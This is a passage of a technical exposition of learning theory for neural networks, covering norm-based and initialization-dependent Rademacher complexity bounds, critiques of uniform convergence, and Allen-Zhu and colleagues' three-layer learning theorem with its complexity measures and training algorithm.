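with one term for every route from the first hidden layer to the output. The same rescaling as before turns $a_k\sigma(g_k)$ into $a_k\pi_k\,\sigma(g_k/\pi_k)$, where $g_k/\pi_k$ has path norm 1. So the best correlation is at most $K$ times that of a single top-layer neuron fed by a member of $\mathcal F_1$. Removing the absolute value costs another factor of 2, contraction deletes the outer ReLU, and what is left is the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F_1$:

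$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\le2K\,\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F_1)\le\frac{4KB}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is the peeling argument. Each layer comes off at the price of a factor of 2, and neither $m_1$ nor $m_2$ enters.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, carried this out for any depth and for a family of norms. With $L$ layers of weights, the factor is $2^{L-1}$. If the incoming weights of each neuron are measured by the $\ell_p$ norm (the $p$-th root of the sum of $p$-th powers) and the neurons of a layer are combined by an $\ell_q$ norm, the bound does not depend on width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Limiting the sum of the squared weights, as weight decay does, corresponds to $p=q=2$ and meets this condition with equality.

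Limiting the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights separately ($p=2$, $q=\infty$) does not qualify, and with two or more hidden layers it does not bound the sample complexity at all. Take a network that produces some labeling of the data, make $H$ copies of its top neuron, and average the copies with weights $1/H$. This leaves the function unchanged, but the averaging neuron's weight vector has length $1/\sqrt H$, so the product of the layers' norms shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt H$. With enough copies, a network can fit any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm. This construction is not available with one hidden layer, where the same limit does work, so a guarantee for one hidden layer need not carry over to two.

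### Frobenius and spectral norms

The Frobenius norm $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Peeling works for it too. If $V$ has rows $v_k$ and $h(x)$ is the output of the layer below, then

$$\left\|\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma(Vh(x_i))\right\|^2=\sum_k\|v_k\|^2\left(\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{v_k^\top}{\|v_k\|}h(x_i)\right)\right)^2.$$

For a fixed total $\sum_k\|v_k\|^2$, the right-hand side is largest when one neuron has all of it, so the number of neurons is again irrelevant.

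Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, used this identity but got rid of the exponential factor. They peel inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then pile up inside the logarithm, where $\log 2^L$ is only $L\log2$. After tuning, the bound is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\le\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1\right)\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_F}{\sqrt N},$$

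where $A_1,\dots,A_L$ are the weight matrices. At 20 layers the factor in brackets is about 6.3, compared with $2^{19}=524{,}288$. For a three-layer network the gain is small, from 4 to about 3.0. Golowich and colleagues also have a version with no depth factor, but its rate in $N$ is slower. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, improved the depth factor further, so that it disappears except when nearly all the early layers have a spectral norm close to their Frobenius norm.

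The spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, the $m\times m$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm $\sqrt m$. The product of the layers' spectral norms also limits how fast the output can change with the input. These properties make spectral norms attractive for a bound, but Golowich and colleagues proved that any bound in spectral norms alone must depend on the width. For some data, the Rademacher complexity of networks with bounded spectral norms is at least of order $\sqrt m\,B\prod_i\|A_i\|_\sigma/\sqrt N$.

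Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore combine the spectral norm with a second one. Let $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ be the sum, over the neurons of a layer, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. For ReLU networks their spectral complexity is

$$R_A=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

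where the $M_i$ are reference matrices that one must choose before seeing the data. The theorem concerns the margin, which is how far the output for the right class exceeds the best of the others. With high probability, the chance of an error on a fresh example is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of order $BR_A\log m/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ up to further logarithms, plus a small term for $\delta$. To prove it, they approximate each weight matrix by an average of a few very simple matrices. The norm determines how many matrices the average needs, and the width only determines how many there are to choose from, which is why it enters through a logarithm.

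They also measured these quantities on AlexNet. The product of spectral norms tracked the gap between test and training error on CIFAR-10, with both true and random labels. It kept growing after the gap had leveled off, but dividing by the margin removed this growth. By normalized margin, CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, is about as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random labels. This ranking is fairly crude, since a network can learn something useful from CIFAR-100 but not from random labels.

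| Source | What must be small | Width factor left over | Depth factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett (1998) | Sum of absolute weights at each neuron | None | One hidden layer, $A^3$ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Path norm, or product of Frobenius norms | None | $2^{L-1}$ |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | Spectral norms and sums of row lengths | $\log m$ | At least $L^{3/2}$ with zero reference matrices |
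| Golowich and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | None | $\sqrt L$ |

### Random initialization

The bounds in the third column of the table solve the problem only if the network's norms stay constant as it gets wider. But training starts from random weights, whose norms grow with width.

Take an $m\times m$ matrix $Z$ between two hidden layers, with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance $1/m$. This scaling is a common choice, because it keeps the signal at about the same strength from one layer to the next. There are $m^2$ entries, each with an expected square of $1/m$, so

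$$\mathbb E\,\|Z\|_F^2=m^2\cdot\frac1m=m.$$

The standard deviation of $\|Z\|_F^2$ is only $\sqrt2$, so the Frobenius norm is almost exactly $\sqrt m$, or 100 when $m=10{,}000$. The spectral norm stays near 2 at every width. Each row has length about 1, so the row lengths sum to about $m$, or 10,000 in this example.

The number of examples required grows with the square of the norm, so this one matrix makes the Frobenius bound require $m=10{,}000$ times as many examples. In the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky with zero reference matrices, the square is of order $m^2=10^8$, the number of weights in the matrix. The path norm sums over $m^2$ routes through the network. If the first-layer rows have length about 1 and the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt m$, each route contributes about $0.8/m$ on average, so $\kappa\approx0.8m$ and its square is also of order $m^2$. At initialization, then,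 the last two bounds are about as bad as counting parameters.

None of this reflects a real danger of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, point out that an untrained network has a generalization gap of order $1/\sqrt N$ at any width, because its weights were chosen without using the data. Its norms are large because they measure distance from the all-zero network, and the random initialization of a wide network is far from zero. Nagarajan and Kolter propose measuring distance from the initialization instead.

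### Distance from initialization

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers of varying width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the distance $r$ between the initial and final weights (the square root of the sum of squared changes). This distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the network got wider, with at most a slight, logarithmic rise at very large widths. It grew when they corrupted the labels, which the networks then had to memorize.

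For networks with linear neurons, they proved that a limit on $r$ is enough for a bound with no polynomial dependence on the width. The reason is easy to see without biases. In a linear three-layer network the signs pass straight through the matrices:

$$\sum_i\xi_i\,a^\top VWx_i=a^\top VW\left(\sum_i\xi_ix_i\right)\le\|a\|\,\|V\|_\sigma\,\|W\|_\sigma\left\|\sum_i\xi_ix_i\right\|.$$

The bound depends on the weight matrices only through their spectral norms. These are at most $c+r$ for a constant $c$, because the random initial matrices have bounded spectral norm and a change of Frobenius norm $r$ adds at most $r$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most $(c+r)^3B/\sqrt N$. This argument doesn't work for ReLU neurons, because the random signs can't be moved past the activations, and Nagarajan and Kolter left that case open.

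In their measurements, the distance also grew with the number of training examples $N$, typically at a rate between $N^{0.25}$ and $N^{0.4}$. If it grew at even the slower rate in a three-layer network, $(c+r)^3/\sqrt N$ would be of order $N^{0.75-0.5}=N^{0.25}$, so the bound would get worse with more data.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) studies whether limiting the distance from initialization is enough to bound the sample complexity of functions $x\mapsto f(Wx)$. Inputs have length at most 1, $\|W-W_0\|_F\le R$, and $f$ is any fixed function with slope at most 1. If $W_0=0$, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the dimensions of $W$, but it is exponential in $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms in the exponent. If $W_0$ can be nonzero, no bound independent of the dimensions exists. For any $N$,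 Magen and Shamir construct a $W_0$ with spectral norm $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ and a function $f$ such that matrices within distance 1 of $W_0$ can produce every labeling of $N$ points with margin $\varepsilon$.

In the construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$ of the data point. A small change to the matrix adds the same encoding of the complete list of labels to every output. The function $f$ then looks up the $i$-th entry in the list. The lookup needs both the index and the list, so the starting matrix matters even when it is tiny.

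Real hidden layers don't look things up in lists, because they apply the same activation to each coordinate separately. For this case, with one hidden layer, Magen and Shamir proved a bound that is completely free of the width and the input dimension. If the output weights have length at most $b$, $\|W_0\|_\sigma\le B_0$, the inputs have length at most $B$ (with $RB\ge2$), and the activation is zero at zero with slope at most $\ell$, a slope that changes at a rate of at most $\mu$, it is enough to have

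$$N=\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\,\tilde O\!\left(\big(1+bB(\ell B_0+(\mu+\ell)R(1+B_0B))\big)^2\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. ReLU has a kink at zero, so no finite $\mu$ works for it. Magen and Shamir don't know whether the smoothness assumption is necessary.

Amit Daniely and Elad Granot also count bits, but more carefully than the crude count of 64 per parameter. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (2019), they use a random code that describes a function approximately, with errors that average out. If $b$ bits are enough to describe any function in the class this way, about $b/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for uniform convergence. Small changes to a matrix take few bits to describe, however many entries the matrix has. Their result covers networks of fixed depth with sigmoid or smoothed ReLU neurons, all layers as wide as the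 input dimension $d$, and input coordinates between $-1$ and 1. If the weight matrices have spectral norms of order 1 and each is within Frobenius distance $R$ of its reference matrix, $\tilde O(dR^2/\varepsilon^2)$ examples are enough, whereas counting parameters gives a bound that grows with $d^2$. The factor $d$ is also the largest squared length of such an input. Their later paper treats networks with one hidden layer and other activations. According to Magen and Shamir, its bound still depends logarithmically on the width and the input dimension.

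### A path norm measured from the start

Lei and Xie combined the two ideas, in networks with one hidden layer and any activation of bounded slope. They replace the path norm by

$$\kappa_0=\sum_{j=1}^m|a_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|_2,$$

where $w_j^{(0)}$ are the initial weights of neuron $j$. This is at most $\|a\|\,\|W-W^{(0)}\|_F$, with equality when all neurons move equally far and have output weights of equal size. If the output weights are all $1/\sqrt m$ and only one neuron moves, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. For a single output and ReLU neurons, their bound on the generalization gap is

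$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|a\|}{N}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\sigma(w_j^{(0)\top}x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa_0}{N}\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\right),$$

plus the usual term for $\delta$. The first part is the price of choosing output weights for the initial random neurons, and the second is the price of moving the neurons.

When distances are measured from zero, all neurons share the same set of functions $\sigma(u^\top x)$, so adding neurons doesn't change the best correlation. Here each neuron has its own starting point, and dividing its change by the distance moved gives a different set of functions for each neuron. Lei and Xie sort the possible movements of each neuron into shells whose radii double, and bound the best correlation over all shells and neurons together. Taking the best of $m$ different sets introduces a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. In their formula, going from 64 neurons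 to 262,144 raises this factor from about 7.8 to about 11.5.

They also proved that one can't do much better for the class of networks with $\|W-W^{(0)}\|_F\le R_W$ and $\|a\|\le R_a$. If $r_0$ is the length of the shortest initial weight vector and $R_W\ge r_0$, then for ReLU neurons

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\ge\frac{(R_W-r_0)R_a}{4\sqrt2\,N}\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{R_a}{2\sqrt2\,N}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\sigma(w_j^{(0)\top}x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

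Both parts of the upper bound have a counterpart in the lower bound, so the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors once $R_W$ is well above $r_0$. Moving a single neuron is enough to produce the first term.

Most norm-based bounds are hopelessly large when someone puts in the numbers from a trained network, often far above 1, where a bound on an error rate says nothing. Lei and Xie computed theirs, with all constants, for ReLU networks on two tasks:

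| | MNIST, digit 1 or 7 | CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Input coordinates | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Hidden neurons | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 20 | 50 |
| Value of their bound | Below 1 at every width | Below 1 at every width |

They repeated each run with five random seeds. Of all the bounds they compared, including those of Golowich and colleagues and of Magen and Shamir (without its smoothness parameter), only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights in its hidden layer, more than 20,000 per training image, so this is a real achievement, though a modest one. Guessing is right about half the time on these tasks, so a bound has to be below 0.5 to show that a network does better than guessing. The tasks are also easy, the networks have only one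 hidden layer, and training stopped as soon as the training error was below 0.1, which gave the weights less time to change.

### Does training find small weights?

Allen-Zhu and colleagues object to norm-based bounds as an explanation of why overparameterized networks learn, for two reasons. First, such a bound covers any network with small norms but does not show that training finds one. Second, if the norms stay fixed while $m$ grows, the network may effectively have only a few active neurons, in which case it is not really overparameterized.

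The objection about training holds for the theorems above. Golowich and colleagues note that a standard argument over a doubling series of norm limits gives a guarantee for any trained network in terms of its actual norms. This guarantee applies only to that particular network and doesn't predict that the next one will be any good. A small-norm solution may also be hard to find even if one exists. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that, under assumptions from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, can learn all functions that networks with one hidden layer represent once the allowed norm grows slightly faster than the input dimension. Liu and colleagues describe optimization over their path-norm class as NP-hard in general.

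A simple calculation supports the objection about active neurons. If $\|V\|_F\le C$, at most $C^2/\tau^2$ neurons can have incoming weights of length $\tau$ or more. For $C=10$ and $\tau=1$ that is 100 neurons, whether the network has ten thousand or ten million. Many small neurons can still add up to something, but a small network can approximate their sum. To build one from a one-hidden-layer network with path norm $K$, we can sample $k$ neurons at random, choosing neuron $j$ with probability proportional to $|a_j|\|w_j\|$, and average them with suitable signs and scaling. The average equals the original network in expectation, and its mean squared error on any input is at most $K^2B^2/k$. With $K=10$ and $B=1$, 10,000 neurons bring the typical error down to 0.1, no matter how wide the original was. So a network of limited size can approximate any function with a fixed path norm to a given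 accuracy.

Measuring the weights from their initialization deals with this objection much better. Every neuron starts with weights of ordinary size and can stay active while moving only $r/\sqrt m$. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky covers two hidden layers of ReLU neurons and allows the initial weights as reference matrices. But if the movement is spread evenly across neurons, the row lengths of the weight change add up to $m\cdot r/\sqrt m=r\sqrt m$, so the number of examples the bound requires still grows in proportion to $m$. Lei and Xie's bound avoids this for one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's does for deeper networks with smooth neurons.

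Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use a different regularity. The weight matrices of trained deep networks tend to have approximately low rank, so a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. For width $m$, rank $\rho$ and $L$ layers, their sample complexity is of order $m\rho L^2$, up to logarithms. With $m=10{,}000$, $\rho=10$ and three layers, that is 900,000, far below the hundred million parameters. However, the bound still grows with the width.

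The evidence on whether training stays close to its starting point is partly empirical, from measurements like Nagarajan and Kolter's. Lei and Xie cite proofs that gradient methods keep the distance bounded in certain settings. Explaining learning also requires a proof that a network with low training risk lies within that distance and that SGD reaches it, and a bound on the generalization gap doesn't establish either.

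### When uniform convergence fails

All the bounds so far rest on uniform convergence over some class of networks. In another 2019 paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this approach may fail whatever class is chosen. Nagarajan (2021) restates their conclusion in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, saying that there are overparameterized settings in which any uniform convergence bound is vacuous.

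Their linear example is easy to reproduce with slightly different numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The input consists of one coordinate equal to $y$ and a noise vector $z$ with $D=100N$ Gaussian coordinates of variance $2N/D$, so that $\|z\|^2\approx2N$. A gradient step from zero gives, up to scale, the classifier

$$w=\sum_iy_ix_i=\Big(N,\ \sum_iy_iz_i\Big).$$

On a fresh example, $y\,w^\top x$ equals $N$ plus a noise term with standard deviation about $0.2N$. The classifier is wrong only if the noise falls at least five standard deviations below its mean. This happens less than once in a million examples, so the true generalization gap is almost zero.

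If we reverse the noise vector in every training example and keep the labels, $y_i\,w^\top x_i$ becomes about $N-2N=-N$, again give or take $0.2N$, so $w$ misclassifies nearly all the reversed examples. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold on typical samples, including this one, and for all the classifiers that training typically produces, including $w$. On the reversed sample, $w$ has a training error near 1 and a population error near 0. So the bound can't be much below 1, even if we restrict the class to the classifiers that the algorithm outputs. Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behavior in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres.

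One reply is that the misleading classifier in the example looks worse on the sample than it is, whereas a guarantee only has to exclude classifiers that look better than they are. Rademacher complexity controls both directions and can't use this difference, but other arguments can. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a linear regression problem in which ordinary uniform convergence also fails. It recovers the right answer by requiring uniform convergence only over predictors with small norm and zero training error, which excludes pairs like $w$ and the reversed sample. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the learned predictor with a substitute that fits the training data less closely, and applies uniform convergence to the substitute.

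Magen and Shamir found a case where learning doesn't need uniform convergence. Suppose the loss is convex in $Wx$ with slope at most $\ell$, inputs have length at most 1, and $\|W-W_0\|_F\le R$. A standard theorem, proved by analyzing the steps of SGD, guarantees that SGD comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best matrix's loss after $R^2\ell^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, whatever the dimensions of $W$. Yet they constructed a convex loss for which the same class can fit arbitrarily many points in every possible way, given enough rows and columns.

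Allen-Zhu and colleagues also analyze the training algorithm, but they still use Rademacher complexity for the networks it can reach. The critique does not rule out this approach, because it concerns particular learning problems, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap is small for the problems they study.

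## The three-layer learning theorem

Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare their learner with a class of simple functions broader than small three-layer networks, and they train the learner with a more complicated procedure than ordinary SGD.

### The target functions

Every input $x$ has length 1 and last coordinate $1/2$. This costs nothing, since one can rescale bounded inputs and append two coordinates to them. A target function has $k$ outputs, for instance one score for each class of image, and its $r$-th output is

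$$f_r^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}a^*_{r,i}\;\Phi_i\big(S_{1,i}(x)\big)\;S_{2,i}(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad S_{h,i}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p_2}v^*_{h,i,j}\,\phi_{h,j}\big(\langle w^*_{h,j},x\rangle\big)\quad\text{for }h=1,2.$$

The asterisks mark quantities in the target that the learner doesn't know. Each $w^*$ is a vector of length 1, so $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ is a number between $-1$ and 1 that measures how far $x$ points in the direction $w^*$. An inner function $\phi$ transforms this number. Each of the two inner sums adds $p_2$ such terms, with weights $v^*$ that form a vector of length 1 for each $i$. The outer function $\Phi_i$ transforms the first sum, and the result is multiplied by the second. The output is a sum of $p_1$ of these products, weighted by coefficients $a^*_{r,i}$ between $-1$ and 1. All the functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ must be smooth, with a Taylor series.

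Ordinary small three-layer networks are a special case. Let $\phi_{2,1}$ be the constant function 1 and let $v^*_{2,i}=(1,0,\dots,0)$. The second sum is then equal to 1, which leaves

$$f_r^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}a^*_{r,i}\,\Phi_i\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p_2}v^*_{i,j}\,\phi_j(\langle w^*_j,x\rangle)\Big).$$

This is a network with $p_2$ neurons in its first hidden layer and $p_1$ in its second. It needs no separate biases, because the constant last coordinate of $x$ supplies them in the first layer and a shift of $\Phi_i$ supplies them in the second.

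With the second sum in use, the class also contains products of different measurements of the input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues test their learners on one such function,

$$\big(\sin 3x_1+\sin 3x_2+\sin 3x_3-2\big)^2\cos 7x_4,$$

which has $p_1=1$ and $p_2=3$. The three sines are inner functions, the outer function subtracts 2 and squares, and the cosine is the second sum. (The weights $v^*$ are $1/\sqrt3$ each, so the outer function is really $\Phi(z)=(\sqrt3z-2)^2$.) The theorem also holds for a slightly larger class, in which each inner term may carry an extra factor $\langle w,x\rangle$ for some direction $w$ perpendicular to its own $w^*$.

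### Measuring how complicated a function is

Both $p_1$ and $p_2$ count neurons, but a neuron that computes $\sin(50z)$ is harder to learn than one that computes $\sin z$. To account for this, Allen-Zhu and colleagues write a function as its Taylor series $\phi(z)=\sum_i c_iz^i$ and define two weighted sums of the coefficients:

$$\mathfrak C_s(\phi,R)=C^*\sum_{i=0}^\infty(i+1)^{1.75}R^i|c_i|,$$

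$$\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,R)=\sum_{i\ge0}|c_i|\,(C^*R)^i\;+\;\sum_{i\ge0}|c_i|\,(C^*R)^i\Big(\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{i}\Big)^{i/2}.$$

Here $R$ is the size of $\phi$'s arguments, $\varepsilon$ is an accuracy, and $C^*$ is a "sufficiently large constant", with a suggested value of $10^4$. For $i=0$, the last factor in the second sum counts as 1.

Both sums penalize high powers of $z$. The constant $C^*$ appears only once in $\mathfrak C_s$, in front of the sum, but it is raised to the power $i$ in $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$, so a $z^5$ term there picks up a factor of $10^{20}$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues intend $\mathfrak C_s$ to measure how many examples it takes to learn $\phi$, and $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ to measure how wide the learner must be. $\mathfrak C_s$ is never larger than $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$, which is at most $\mathfrak C_s(\phi,O(R))$ times a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

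The table gives both for some common functions at $R=1$. The numbers in the middle column come from summing the series.

| Function | $\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1)$ | $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| $z^2$ | $6.8\,C^*$ | Grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| $\sin z$ | $5.45\,C^*$ | Grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $\cos z$ | $5.2\,C^*$ | Grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ |
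| $e^z$ | $10.6\,C^*$ | Grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ |
| sigmoid$(z)$ | $1.6\,C^*$ | At most a power of $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $\tanh z$ | $14.9\,C^*$ | At most a power of $1/\varepsilon$ |

The last two rows require truncating the Taylor series. The series of $\tanh z$ converges only for $|z|<\pi/2$, so multiplying its coefficients by $(C^*)^i$ makes the sum infinite. Cutting the series off at a degree of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ keeps the sum finite and still approximates the function to within $\varepsilon$. The largest factor is then $C^*$ to a power of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Truncation doesn't work for $\tanh 2z$, because its series converges only for $|z|<\pi/4$. Even $\mathfrak C_s$ is then infinite at $R=1$, and the truncated series doesn't approximate the function well.

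### The learner and its training

The learner is the three-layer ReLU network $F$ from the first section, without the final bias and with a separate vector of output weights for each of the $k$ outputs. All of its weights and biases start as independent Gaussians with mean 0. The variance is $1/m_1$ for $W$ and $b_1$, $1/m_2$ for $V$ and $b_2$, and 1 for the output weights, so the initial output is about the same size at any width. Training changes only $W$ and $V$, the weights of the two hidden layers.

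Write $W^{(0)}$ and $V^{(0)}$ for the initial matrices and $W'$ and $V'$ for the changes. Each step of SGD picks a random training example and moves $W'$ and $V'$ downhill on

$$\ell\Big(\lambda F\big(x;\;W^{(0)}+W^\rho+\Sigma W',\;V^{(0)}+V^\rho+V'\Sigma\big),\,y\Big)+\lambda_v\big\|\sqrt\lambda\,V'\big\|_F^2+\lambda_w\big\|\sqrt\lambda\,W'\big\|_{2,4}^4.$$

The loss $\ell$ must be nonnegative and convex in the prediction. Its slope must be at most 1 and change at a rate of at most 1. When the prediction is zero, the loss must be between 0 and 1.

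The matrices $W^\rho$ and $V^\rho$ are Gaussian perturbations, drawn afresh at every step. The proof uses a theorem about SGD that requires second derivatives, but ReLU has a kink at zero and no second derivative there. Averaging over the perturbations smooths out the kinks. At width 10,000, the perturbation of $W$ is about 1% of the size of the initial entries. The perturbation of $V$ is about 91% of the initial size, and becomes relatively small only in much wider networks.

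The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains $m_1$ random signs, also drawn again at every step. A sign of $-1$ reverses the changes to both the incoming and outgoing weights of the corresponding first-layer neuron. The two reversals cancel when the changes act together, so the joint effect of $W'$ and $V'$ remains as long as the same neurons stay active. The effect of either change alone averages to zero. *Beyond Linearization* (2019) similarly randomizes signs in networks with one hidden layer, which also removes the linear part of the network's response to training and leaves a quadratic part that the NTK omits.

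The regularizer has two penalties. The first is ordinary weight decay on $V'$. The second is the sum of the fourth powers of the row lengths of $W'$, which favors spreading the change over many neurons. Suppose $W'$ has total size $r$. If the whole change is in one neuron, the sum is $r^4$. If the change is spread equally over $m$ neurons, each moves by $r/\sqrt m$ and the sum is $r^4/m$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also trained three-layer networks with ordinary weight decay on $W$ in place of the fourth-power penalty. On their synthetic data set, the test error was about the same and the weights were about as evenly spread, so the fourth power may matter only for the proof.

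The factor $\lambda$ shrinks the whole network. Because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$, multiplying the output by $\lambda$ is the same as multiplying the weights of both hidden layers by $\sqrt\lambda$, with the biases adjusted to match. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that SGD easily adds information to a network but does not easily remove false information, and that shrinking gradually erases this false information.

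The complete procedure, which they call Algorithm 2, runs as follows.

1. Start with $W'=0$, $V'=0$ and $\lambda=1$.
2. Take $T_w$ steps of SGD on the objective above, with some extra Gaussian noise in the steps.
3. Multiply $\lambda$ by $1-\eta$ for a small $\eta$, and return to step 2. After about $\eta^{-1}\log(\log(m_1m_2)/\varepsilon_0)$ rounds, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the desired accuracy, stop. By then $\lambda$ has fallen to some fixed power of $\varepsilon_0/\log(m_1m_2)$, however small $\eta$ is.
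4. Draw one final set of signs and about $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ pairs of perturbations. Output the network whose perturbations give the lowest training loss.

This procedure differs greatly from how people train networks, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked Allen-Zhu and colleagues why standard SGD wouldn't work. They believe that the perturbations and noise are unnecessary in practice, since SGD from a random start is already noisy, but the theorem doesn't cover training without them. Later theorems use other procedures. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) trains one layer at a time. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers gradient descent and SGD on standard fully connected networks with smooth activations, by showing that both methods stay close to NTK regression when the width grows as a power of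 the number of examples.

### The guarantee

Write $\mathfrak C_s(\phi,R)$ for the largest complexity among all the inner functions of the target and $\mathfrak C_s(\Phi,R)$ for the largest among the outer functions, and likewise for $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$. Choose a constant $\gamma$ of at most $1/4$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon_0$ of at most $1/100$. The proof needs to approximate the pieces of the target more finely than this, to within

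$$\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_0}{k\,p_1p_2^2\;\mathfrak C_s\big(\Phi,\,p_2\,\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1)\big)\;\mathfrak C_s(\phi,1)^2}.$$

Theorem 2 of Allen-Zhu and colleagues then says that there is a minimum width

$$M=\mathrm{poly}\Big(Q,\,\frac1\varepsilon\Big),\qquad Q=\mathfrak C_\varepsilon\big(\Phi,\sqrt{p_2}\,\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)\big),$$

with the following property. Let both hidden layers have the same width $m\ge M$, and let the number of training examples satisfy

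$$N\ge\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{k^4\,p_1^2\,p_2\;Q^2\;\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)^2}{\varepsilon_0^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and powers of $\log m_1$ and $\log m_2$. For suitable settings, Algorithm 2 then outputs, with probability at least 99%, a network with

$$R(\lambda F)\le(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon_0.$$

OPT is the population risk of the best target function with these values of $p_1$, $p_2$ and the complexities. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data are distributed or where the labels come from. If no such function fits the data well, OPT is large and the guarantee is weak.

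The factor $1+\gamma$ makes this slightly weaker than standard agnostic learning, which requires a risk of at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$. If the best target function has a risk of 0.20, then $\gamma=1/4$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$ only guarantee a risk of at most 0.26. A smaller $\gamma$ brings this bound closer to 0.21, but the hidden constants depend on $\gamma$ in an unspecified way. The difference disappears when some target function has zero risk.

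With the complexities held fixed, doubling $p_1$ quadruples the bound on $N$, and doubling the number of outputs multiplies it by 16. Halving $\varepsilon_0$ also quadruples the bound, but it halves $\varepsilon$ as well, which increases $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ and can raise the bound further. For sigmoid and tanh, $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$ may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, so the bound can grow much faster than $1/\varepsilon_0^2$.

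The bound on $N$ contains $\mathfrak C_\varepsilon$, even though Allen-Zhu and colleagues introduce $\mathfrak C_s$ as the measure of how many examples are needed. In the three-layer theorem, $\mathfrak C_s$ only helps to set $\varepsilon$. This doesn't make the bound depend on the width $m$, since neither measure does, but it makes the number of examples much larger than the description of the two measures suggests.

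The nested complexity $Q$ matters even more. It evaluates the complexity of the outer function at a range set by the complexity of the inner ones. Some nesting is unavoidable. If the inner function is just $\phi(z)=Cz$ for a large $C$, the composition is $\Phi(Cz)$, and its complexity at range 1 is that of $\Phi$ at range $C$. The cost depends heavily on $\Phi$:

- If $\Phi(z)=z$, the nested complexity is $\sqrt{p_2}\,\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)$, up to a constant and a logarithm. Learning a product of two sums is then about as hard as learning its parts.
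- If $\Phi(z)=z^q$, the inner complexity is raised to the power $q$.
- If $\Phi(z)=\sin z$, the nested complexity is at least $\sinh\!\big(C^*\sqrt{p_2}\,\mathfrak C_\varepsilon(\phi,1)\big)$, which is exponential in the inner complexity. For a sine of sines, this makes the bound on $N$ grow faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon_0$.

The theorem is therefore most useful when the outer function is a low-degree polynomial, as in the test function above. For other outer functions, $N$ is still polynomial in the complexity of the target, but that complexity can be enormous.

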